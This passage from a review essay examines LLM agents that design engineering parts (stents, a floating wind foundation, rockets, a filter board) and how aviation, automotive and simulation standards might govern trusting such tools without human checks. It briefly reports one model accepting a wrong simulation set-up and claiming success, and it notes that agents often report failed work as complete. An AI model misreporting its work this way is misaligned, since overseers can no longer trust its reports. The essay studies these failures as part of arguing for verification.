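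After the first round, the agent proposed six new designs in each condition and predicted the three most strained crowns in each design, for 18 predictions per condition. With the real results, 12 of the 18 were among the five crowns that were most strained in the simulation. With the shuffled results, one was, while 14 were among the five crowns that were most strained according to the shuffled data. Later in the run, the agent aimed its changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations with real results and in neither continuation with shuffled results.

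The test is fairly convincing evidence that the agent used its results. But it is small, nobody simulated the designs it produced, and one of the agent's main changes did not follow the false data. The agent also had to predict each design's score in advance. Its errors fell from 0.010–0.020 in the first round to at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on, although 12 of its 14 predictions were too optimistic.

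In the same experiment, the agent followed false results that looked plausible, so a simulation with the wrong load or material would probably have misled it too.

This makes it more important that a person wrote the stent's simulation set-up. Starostina and colleagues tested six LLMs without that help, in 20 sessions on a much simpler problem, a metal bar whose best shape is already known. The LLM had to write the whole study from a plain description. Five of the models together produced a study of the right problem in ten of their eleven sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three of its other sessions, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and then reported success. The errors included a pulling force of zero and a material that could not deform permanently.

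GPT-6 Astra was one of the models that succeeded, but it had only one session. The test therefore gives good reason not to use weaker models for the set-up, but little evidence for or against using Astra.

### Approval for a floating wind foundation

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* that they submitted their system's design to an outside body. The system, The AI Engineer, designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt (MW) wind turbine. An LLM turns the request into a specification and selects which program to run next. Conventional software finds an efficient layout, scales it up, sets the steel's thickness and simulates the foundation in wind and waves.

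The team submitted the best design to the China Classification Society (CCS), which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. CCS granted it Approval in Principle, an endorsement for designs at the concept or preliminary stage. The documents covered the foundation's stability with an intact and a damaged hull, its motion in waves, its overall strength and its moorings. A panel of experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the basis of the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme weather. The panel could ask about problems the developers had not foreseen, which an automatic checker could not do.

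The approval does not cover detailed design, fabrication, installation or final classification. The AI Engineer does not produce plans for welding or weld inspection. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations cannot resolve the forces of breaking waves, and that any claim about surviving typhoons would need a full-scale prototype.

The approved design also differs from the one the team first submitted, because they answered some of the panel's questions with design revisions. This is normal in such a review, but the paper does not describe the revisions or specify whether the agent or the researchers made them, so a reader cannot tell how close the agent's own version was to passing.

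Yu and colleagues also report that the foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes for TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that took more than 200 people two years. Its estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower. The two savings agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which suggests that the team scaled the cost from the weight of steel. If so, the cost saving is not a separate result. The approval concerns compliance with the rules, so it does not confirm either saving. Detailed design may also add steel to the concept.

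The effort behind the two projects is hard to compare. Preparing the tools and calibrating the scoring took about three person-months, a small effort compared with TuQiang. But TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, and the engineer supplied information about the design, so the new system probably benefited from some of the knowledge gained on the older project.

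### Whether one approval validates the pass mark

Sending every candidate to CCS would be too expensive, so The AI Engineer scores its own designs with what Yu and colleagues call an Automated Reviewer. Steel use counts for 30% of the score, unit cost for 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. To pass, a design needs at least 85 points out of 100 overall and at least 60 on each criterion. The design submitted to CCS scored 91. Yu and colleagues say that its approval confirms that the pass mark is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", and that the system can now screen thousands of designs by itself.

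One approval is weak evidence that the pass mark predicts CCS approval, because the team submitted only its top candidate. If the pass mark worked well, CCS might approve 95% of the designs above it, but if it were useless, CCS might still eventually approve 90% of all carefully prepared concepts, whatever their score. A single approval would be almost equally likely in both cases. To test the pass mark, the team would also have had to submit some low-scoring designs.

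The pass mark of 85 is also a problem because Yu and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of existing projects that had passed a regulatory review. About nine in ten approved projects therefore score below it. The mark may be a sensible standard for an ambitious design, but it does not separate designs that regulators would approve from those they would reject.

The score also measures mostly economy. More than half of it depends on steel and cost, while fatigue life has a small weight. A design with the lowest permitted fatigue score, 60, and full marks for everything else would get

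0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 = 94,

which is higher than the design that CCS approved. In fairness, The AI Engineer does not rely on the score for safety. It separately requires every candidate to meet limits on strength, tilt, vibration and fatigue in simulation. Those checks may well be the reason the design passed, in which case the approval is evidence for them and not for the pass mark.

Yu and colleagues offer one more piece of support. They scored 11 existing floating wind projects with the Automated Reviewer, then scored them again against published rules for such structures. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean that both put the projects in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. With so few projects, this figure is very uncertain. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

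atanh(0.717) ± 1.96/√(11 − 3),

which converts back to correlations from about 0.2 to 0.9. The agreement could be excellent or quite poor.

The paper also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11 projects, since ten would be 91%. The figure fits 49 out of 55, so the team may have counted each of the five parts of the score separately. If the correlation also uses 55 pairs, the formula gives a narrower interval, about 0.56 to 0.83, but this wrongly assumes that the five scores for each project are independent.

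The team produced both sets of scores in the comparison, and it had used the same projects to calibrate the Automated Reviewer. The comparison includes no verdicts from a regulator.

The team could run a better test with only six designs by submitting three from above the pass mark and three from below it, without telling CCS which were which. If the pass mark did not predict approval, the chance that CCS would approve all three designs above it and reject all three below it would be at most 1 in 20. Such a perfect split seems unlikely, though, because most approved projects score below 85.

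### Designs that people built and tested

Nobody has built the stent or the foundation, so errors in the simulated physics could remain undetected. Several other agent-designed objects have now been physically tested, with mixed results.

Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *RocketSmith*, used an agent to design four rockets, 80 to 115 cm long with 3D-printed bodies, and launched them on 3 May 2026. All four flew stably, but only two were fit to fly again after landing. On one of the other two, the charge that releases the parachute fired about four seconds late, and the force of the opening parachute broke the body. The other never separated to release its parachute and hit the ground at high speed.

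The agent simulated the rockets' flight, which went fairly well. The rockets failed in ways it had not simulated, which were whether the body would survive the parachute opening and whether its sections would separate. The flight predictions were also somewhat optimistic, as the two rockets that carried altimeters reached 81% and 84% of their predicted heights. Two rockets are too few to establish a pattern, but both fell short by a similar amount, so the simulation may well understate drag or some other loss.

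People also sliced the parts for printing, filled cracks with epoxy and designed some components themselves. Pak and colleagues report that the best-performing rocket also had the most human involvement.

A circuit board gives a clearer example of autonomy. *JARVIS* (2026), by Zhou, Hong and colleagues, describes an agent that designed a filter to remove the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, then built and tested it with a robot arm and desktop machines. After a person approved the plan, the agent worked for 2 hours and 39 minutes without help. It had set itself a target of reducing the hum by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its original amplitude. The finished board reduced it by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340.

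The agent had also required the filter to leave other frequencies unchanged, but the board weakened low ones. The agent traced the fault to how the filter interacted with the load on its output and drew a new board, but tested it only in simulation. Before the run, Zhou and colleagues rehearsed the whole job in simulation and found five defects, including one in the test plan that would have led it to reject a correct board. The physical result is strong evidence about this board, but it comes from one board and one run, and the same agent chose the requirements and ran the test.

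Press reports of AI-designed hardware often contain much less information. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration dropped an AI-designed flight vehicle twice from 32,000 feet. The article doesn't give results from the drops or specify which design decisions the AI made.

Nehme and colleagues' physical tests are the most informative because the team built every robot design that passed a task in simulation instead of picking a favourite. After the first 15 robots all failed on the real course, an agent corrected the simulator by requesting bench measurements of the parts and comparing videos of real runs with their simulations. With the corrected simulator, 66% of the new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real obstacle. The rate fell from 77% on the easiest level to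 68% on the middle one and 42% on the hardest, so the average overstates reliability on hard problems.

The team then showed the agents videos of the 18 failures on the two easier levels and asked for new designs. After one redesign, only 5 of the 18 still failed, which raised the success rate on those levels from 73% to 93%. The agents were correcting known failures on a course they had already seen, so 93% is not the rate to expect on a new obstacle. The result does show how much agents can improve their designs after a single physical test, at least when a failed design uses up only a few hours and some plastic parts.

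### From one design to the system that made it

An independent examination is evidence about the design, so the CCS approval would be equally good evidence if a person had designed the foundation. A developer who wants to build it can rely on the approval for the questions that CCS considered, and then pay for detailed design as usual. A foundation for a site with deeper water would need another review, even if the same system designed it.

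The approval is much weaker evidence about The AI Engineer. It shows that the system, with its preparation and the later revisions, can lead to an approved concept. A single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and even that bound assumes a randomly chosen design, whereas Yu and colleagues chose the highest scorer from a large search. They write that the LLM's decisions vary from run to run and recommend repeating the whole process several times for regulatory work, but they do not report how often it would produce a design of this quality.

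The stent study is more useful here because some of its tests concern the agent's behaviour and not just its best design. On the plate with a hole, four LLMs each had three runs, and 9 of the 12 runs beat Tosca. The improvements ranged from 27% to 47%, and all three of GPT-6 Astra's runs were between 40% and 45%. But on a simpler stent problem with only four values to choose, a good conventional optimiser's results were close to the agent's. The agent's advantage seems to depend on there being many more values to choose than simulations available.

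Starostina and colleagues could learn more by running all 14 designs from the clean run through the fuller model. At 39 hours each, this would take about 23 days if done one after another. The results would show whether designs that score well in the simple model generally hold up in the fuller one, which the single pilot design cannot show. To learn how often the agent succeeds, they would still need more clean runs, including runs on other parts.

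A firm that examines every design may not need a reliable agent. If half of an agent's stents fail the fuller model, the firm will need about two checks for each stent it accepts, and the agent may still save money. Safety then depends on how well the examination catches faults. The fuller model can reject a stent that is too weak when crimped, but if its material data are wrong, it may accept a bad stent every time.

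## Standards for using a design tool without checking its output

A firm that stops examining each design has to rely on the tool that produced it. Standards bodies faced this problem long before LLMs, with compilers, code checkers and simulation programs. Their rules start with how much harm a wrong output could do in the tool's intended use, and whether anything would catch the error before it did that harm.

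The main aviation rules cover software that runs on aircraft, and the car rules cover electrical and electronic systems, so neither legally governs a design agent that sizes a bracket. But regulators are starting to apply the same logic to AI. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

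### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

DO-178C is the main standard for developing aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published both in 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises them as one of the acceptable ways to comply with European rules.

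Developers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying its output, according to Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it does a specific job correctly in a specific project. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a note on tool qualification, says a tool doesn't need to be qualified if it plays no part in showing compliance.

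Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The required level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the level of the aircraft software, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would have minor effects).

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
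| Miss an error, when developers also use the tool to justify skipping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that skipping other checks matters because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification. At TQL-4, the developer has to describe everything the tool does and verify that the tool matches the description. If the tool or its operating environment changes later, EASA expects an analysis of what the change affects.

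These levels give developers a good reason to rely on a checker. A program that writes level A software must be qualified at TQL-1. If a second program checks everything the first one writes, the developer may be able to qualify only the checker, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. Putting fixed checks around an LLM follows the same idea.

### Cars: whether anything would catch the error

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, assigns each tool a confidence level. The first step is to decide whether an error in the tool could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. If it could, the level depends on how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the error. Siemens summarises the ratings:

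| Confidence that the process would prevent or detect an error | Tool confidence level (TCL) | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | None |
| Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Anything less | TCL3 | Required |

A tool that cannot cause a breach is always TCL1. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* stresses that the level depends on how the tool is used, so the same tool can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another.

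The evidence a developer should provide depends partly on how severe the possible harm is. itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four methods: confidence from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools and the most hazardous functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two more strongly than the first two. A long record of successful runs, such as Xu and colleagues' 432, is therefore among the weaker kinds of evidence in those cases.

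### Simulation: influence and consequence

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009B, covers the simulation itself. It grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An engineer first rates how much the simulation influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision could be:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
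|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other information) | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red uses are clear candidates for all 43 of the standard's requirements. For yellow uses, managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply the requirements. There is no strong reason to apply them to green uses.

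The standard also grades the evidence on five factors covering the model's development and six covering its use. For the top grade in validation, all the model's outputs must agree well with data from the real system, across its full range of operation and in its real environment. NASA advises against combining the grades. Keeping them separate prevents excellent record-keeping from making up for a missing physical test.

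The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a similar standard for medical devices, V&V 40. The developer states the model's context of use, meaning the exact question it will help answer, and rates the model's risk by how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should match how much people rely on it. Slides about the standard, published by NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute, add that developers who can't produce the planned evidence may have to redefine the context of use, which usually means claiming less.

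The magnesium stent in the previous section would fall under these rules if someone wanted to sell it. Pathmanathan (2024) notes in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against planned, well-controlled bench tests. US regulators have since extended the approach to other kinds of evidence, but the stent has not yet been bench-tested.

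### One agent, two uses

Suppose the 900 N bracket from the first section will hold equipment above people's heads, so a failure could kill someone. In one use, an agent ranks 40 rough layouts, and an engineer independently analyses the best three and load-tests the winner. In another, the agent sets the final thickness, and a workshop makes the bracket without anyone checking the result.

| Rule, applied by analogy | Screening 40 layouts | Final sizing with no check |
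|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No qualification, because the engineer verifies the layouts that go forward | TQL-1, because the agent could put a catastrophic error into the product |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| NASA-STD-7009B | Yellow: controlling influence, minor consequence | Red: controlling influence, catastrophic consequence |
| V&V 40 | Low risk, modest evidence | High risk, strong evidence |

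Screening is yellow rather than green because the ranking is based only on the simulation, and a bad ranking could waste a week or two. It needs only modest evidence. If the agent enters 90 N instead of 900 N for every layout, a linear analysis still ranks them by stress in the right order, although the same mistake would be disastrous in final sizing. A mistake in only some of the layouts is worse for screening, because it can eliminate the best one. The engineer's later analysis covers only the winners and won't reveal this, so it would be sensible to re-analyse a few randomly chosen rejects as well.

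Final sizing requires much more evidence. The developer would have to define exactly which brackets the agent may size, describe and verify what the software does when sizing them, and compare its predictions with load tests on real brackets across that range. An independent reviewer should check the work. Many simulations completed without reported errors can't replace this evidence, because completed simulations provide little information about undetected errors, and demonstrating a very low failure rate takes too many trials.

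A physical test of every bracket would lower these demands considerably. If the workshop loads each one to 1,200 N before installation, it has a high chance of catching a thin bracket, which could justify TCL1. The simulation's influence would probably drop to minor, and the NASA rating would drop from red to yellow. But the test load has to come from the client's brief, not the agent's files, because if the agent misread the load, the test would use the same wrong number. A single loading won't show whether the bracket will crack after a million small vibrations.

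### Requirements that a language model strains

Tool qualification assumes that the developer can describe what the tool does. Pothon explains that the requirements should also list the ways the tool can fail and define how it responds to each. A developer can do this for code that draws a bracket from five dimensions, but nobody can fully describe how an LLM will respond to every possible brief. EASA acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

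Ordinary tests also assume that a tool that handles an input correctly once will do so every time. An LLM may respond differently to the same input, so developers need to run each test repeatedly. They can limit the problem by having the LLM fill in a specification from the brief once, saving it, and using ordinary code for the rest. This makes the simulation repeatable, but the LLM's interpretation of the brief can still vary.

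Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require engineers to keep the versions of the model, prompt and tools fixed and to log them, so that they can reproduce a run or at least trace why it differed. But their industry takes about a decade to develop a product, and few LLM providers will keep one version available that long. When a programmer changes a unit converter, a colleague can read the changed lines and work out what to retest, but a new LLM may behave differently on any task.

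Simulation standards also cover the source of a model's data. In a handbook for applying its standard, NASA (2026) distinguishes AI that serves as the simulation model, AI that supplies the model's inputs and AI that automates a step in the work. Design agents often do the last two. NASA wants engineers to assess how using AI affects the credibility of the results, but warns that an AI model can be difficult or impossible to evaluate when its training data is hidden, as it often is even for "open" models.

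The handbook has little specific guidance on LLMs because most generative AI tools are outside its scope. This gap may matter less for a design agent if the LLM only fills in a form, because an engineer can check the form against the brief without knowing anything about the training data.

### Can fixed checks carry the claim?

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers and colleagues get much of the reliability of their carbon dioxide storage simulations from ordinary code. If code builds the difficult parts of the setup and blocks every result that fails a check, a firm might be able to qualify the code without qualifying the LLM.

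Their system accepts a simulation only if it finishes, passes every applicable physics check and matches the request in both its inputs and its outputs. Missing data also prevents acceptance. Moving the key calculations into code raised the number of accepted simulations from 0 to 20 out of 20 (see the first section).

Another comparison reran 20 saved input files with and without the code that tidies them, for example by removing a material defined twice. The number of files accepted rose from 9 without the code to all 20 with it. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that ordinary code can remove many of an LLM's errors on a familiar kind of problem.

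These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems. The system succeeded in all 20 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 84% to 100% for its success rate, but all 20 were repeats of two problems that Taverniers and colleagues had used while developing the code. In the repair tests, the system fixed all three planted faults with one small edit each and left valid files alone, but the faults matched repairs it already supported. Taverniers and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and propose testing the system on problems kept separate from development.

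#### Errors that the checks missed

Taverniers and colleagues tested the physics checks alone by switching off the input checks and planting seven faults. Five stopped the run or failed a check. The other two were the leaky sealing layer from the first section and a negative density for the solid rock, which passed because the density check applied only to the fluid. The full system rejects a negative rock density before the run.

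Simulations with numerical errors can also pass physics checks. In one test, the researchers made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off a feature that steadies the solver. The simulation passed every physics check, although its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%, far above the 1% limit for reproducing it. They found the difference by comparing the two runs, but a new design job has no earlier run to compare with.

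Some checks are deliberately loose. One compares the requested permeability, a measure of how easily fluid moves through rock, with the values in the input file. The check passes if any value is within a factor of 12 of the request, so it can catch a wrong unit but not the right value in the wrong layer. The system also logs the default values its code supplies but not the ones the LLM makes up, so an engineer reading the log can't always tell which numbers came from the client.

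An LLM reviewer might fill these gaps. Taverniers and colleagues tested one on 12 faulty inputs that had passed the coded checks, and on the 12 correct originals. It found all 12 faults but approved only one correct input, sending the other 11 to a person. If these rates held and 5 in 100 inputs were faulty, about 92 of the 100 would go to a person, so the system would still depend on human supervision. The researchers had set a pass mark in advance, and they excluded the reviewer from their main results when it fell short.

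WindPilot's LLM reviewer also caught a wrong setting that coded checks had passed, so a model can be a useful addition to such checks. But it needs to raise far fewer false alarms before it can replace an engineer.

#### How much the checks can support

Fixed checks can support the claim that a simulation matches a written specification and obeys a list of physical rules, but they can't show that the list is complete. If the checks compare the input file with values that an LLM extracted from the brief, they also can't show that the specification is right, because one misreading of the brief will affect both sides of the comparison.

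The checks also need evidence that they work. By DO-178C's logic, a checker that replaces an engineer's review would need qualification at TQL-4 for the most critical work. Taverniers and colleagues fed 15 violations into their physics checks, which caught all of them and raised no false alarm on the correct case. This is the right kind of test, but it bypassed the code that reads values from the simulation files, and an error there could make a sound check useless.

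The preparation required is another limit on unchecked use. Taverniers and colleagues write that new physics or new kinds of request need new construction rules and checks. A firm that makes thousands of similar brackets can spread the cost of developing these over all of them, while a consultancy with a different problem every month may find it cheaper to have an engineer check each result.

### A safety case for the bracket agent

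A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It should also include defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Safety cases suit design agents because no standard test covers everything that can go wrong.

Suppose a developer claims that an agent can size L-shaped aluminium brackets for a single steady load of up to 2,000 N without review. The case could look like this:

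| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches the brief | Client confirms dimensions and load on a drawing; tests with ambiguous briefs | The client approves without reading |
| The simulation matches the specification | Code compares the solver's own input file with the specification; planted faults | The code ignores a field, such as the direction of the load |
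| The predicted strength is accurate | Mesh refinement; load tests on brackets from across the range | The real metal is weaker than the test samples |
| The agent refuses other jobs | Briefs just outside the limits | A brief mentions "a running motor" but not the word "vibration" |
| The evidence still applies | Fixed software versions; repeated tests after every change | The provider updates the LLM without notice |

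The first row is the hardest to support without a human check. The client can provide that check by confirming a drawing, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of simulation. Without this check, the developer would need strong evidence that the LLM interprets briefs correctly, and qualification works least well for that part of the system.

Each defeater needs an answer, though an honest developer will leave some open. The developer could deal with weak metal by testing a sample from each batch. If there is no good way to detect from a loosely worded brief that a load vibrates, the developer can require clients to state whether the load is steady. An approval like the one for the wind foundation would add little to this case, because it concerns one design and the claim covers every bracket in the range.

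A hazard analysis can help find defeaters. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the control actions that could cause them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to LLM tools that perform safety analysis, treating the LLM, the checks, the final release step and the engineer on call as parts of one system. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a specific point in the code. For the bracket agent, the same exercise might reveal that the release step accepts a report left over from an earlier run.

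Researchers are also using LLMs to write possible defeaters, the subject of *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), and to review safety cases, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025). This could turn up more objections with little effort, but it shouldn't be the only way to find them, since a model may miss a problem in the safety case that it also missed in the design.

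### Rules for AI in late 2026

EASA divides aviation AI into four levels by its relationship with the person using it. EASA describes them as follows:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions.
- Level 1 supports a person's analysis or decisions.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

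Concept screening would be Level 1, and final sizing with no check most resembles Level 3. These levels are unrelated to Synopsys' scale, whose top level still includes human approvals.

Guidance for Level 3 is the newest and least settled. In June, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which explores Level 3 for the first time, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, it had responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

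Industry groups are writing a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. In a presentation that month, Jahn (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December 2026.

ED-324 concerns products that contain machine learning, such as a system that recognises runways. A bracket designed by an agent contains none, so ED-324 would not directly cover the bracket or the agent. EASA's September paper fits design agents better because it discusses tools, but it is a contribution to an international discussion and has no legal force. For now, a firm that wants regulators to accept an unsupervised agent will probably have to negotiate with them, case by case, what evidence is required.

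### Who takes responsibility

Professional rules may prevent unsupervised use even if an agent is very reliable. In the United States, state laws generally allow a licensed engineer to seal a design only if they prepared it or directly supervised the work. An engineer who seals a design is answerable for it, and can lose their licence for stamping drawings without examining them. Many engineers who design manufactured products don't need a licence, but their employers remain responsible for what they sell.

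Engineers already rely on software they can't fully inspect. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) points out that safety-critical industries accept tools with uncertified inner workings if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues follow this approach by having engineers review the plan and sign off on the results. This argument for accepting uncertified tools doesn't apply if nobody verifies the output.

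An engineer could take responsibility for a method and its limits instead of for each result. Builders already use published span tables to size ordinary floor joists without hiring an engineer for every house. This works because the tables cover a narrow set of cases and stay the same until a new edition is issued. An agent limited to one family of brackets, with fixed software and a reliable way of refusing other jobs, could come close to meeting the same conditions. If an agent accepts any brief, no engineer can know in advance what they are taking responsibility for.

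### Whether agents should meet a stricter standard than engineers

Human engineers also misread briefs and enter wrong loads, and nobody asks them to prove a failure rate of one in 10,000. Pothon writes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, as long as they were at least as dependable as the manual processes they replaced. Suppose engineers, with their usual checks, get 2% of brackets wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong. Refusing to use the agent until its error rate falls to 0.1% would mean 20 bad brackets per thousand in the meantime, instead of 10.

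Agents can also leave better records. *AI as Consumer and Participant* describes a common weakness in safety-critical engineering, where people reconstruct the reasons for a decision at certification review. A design agent's harness can record every input, change and check as it happens, although the LLM's explanation of a choice may still be wrong.

The best argument for a stricter standard is that copies of an agent can all make the same mistake. If 100 firms each design one bracket with a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, an average of one bracket will be wrong, and ten or more wrong brackets would be extremely unlikely. If every firm uses the same agent and the errors are perfectly shared, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. The brackets could be in use before anyone finds the mistake.

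An engineer can also lose a licence or face a lawsuit, which gives them a personal reason to stop when a number looks odd. A firm can be liable for its agent's mistakes, but the agent has no comparable stake, and agents often report failed work as complete.

A fair comparison between a design agent and an engineer has to include any checks on their work. In safety-critical work, a colleague normally reviews an engineer's calculations, so an agent working alone should be at least as reliable as the engineer and reviewer together. EASA's position that AI cannot lower safety expectations supports the same minimum standard.

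Requiring an agent to cause no more harm than this combination seems reasonable for most parts, with a stricter limit where one shared error could affect many products at once. Approving an agent should also take more evidence than approving a person. A licence and years of good work are fairly good evidence that an engineer can handle a slightly different bracket, because engineers who understand one usually understand the other. This inference is much less safe for agents, whose scores drop on unfamiliar cases. Firms would also need to measure how often their reviewed human designs are wrong. Few of the developers' reports include even a basic comparison with an engineer.
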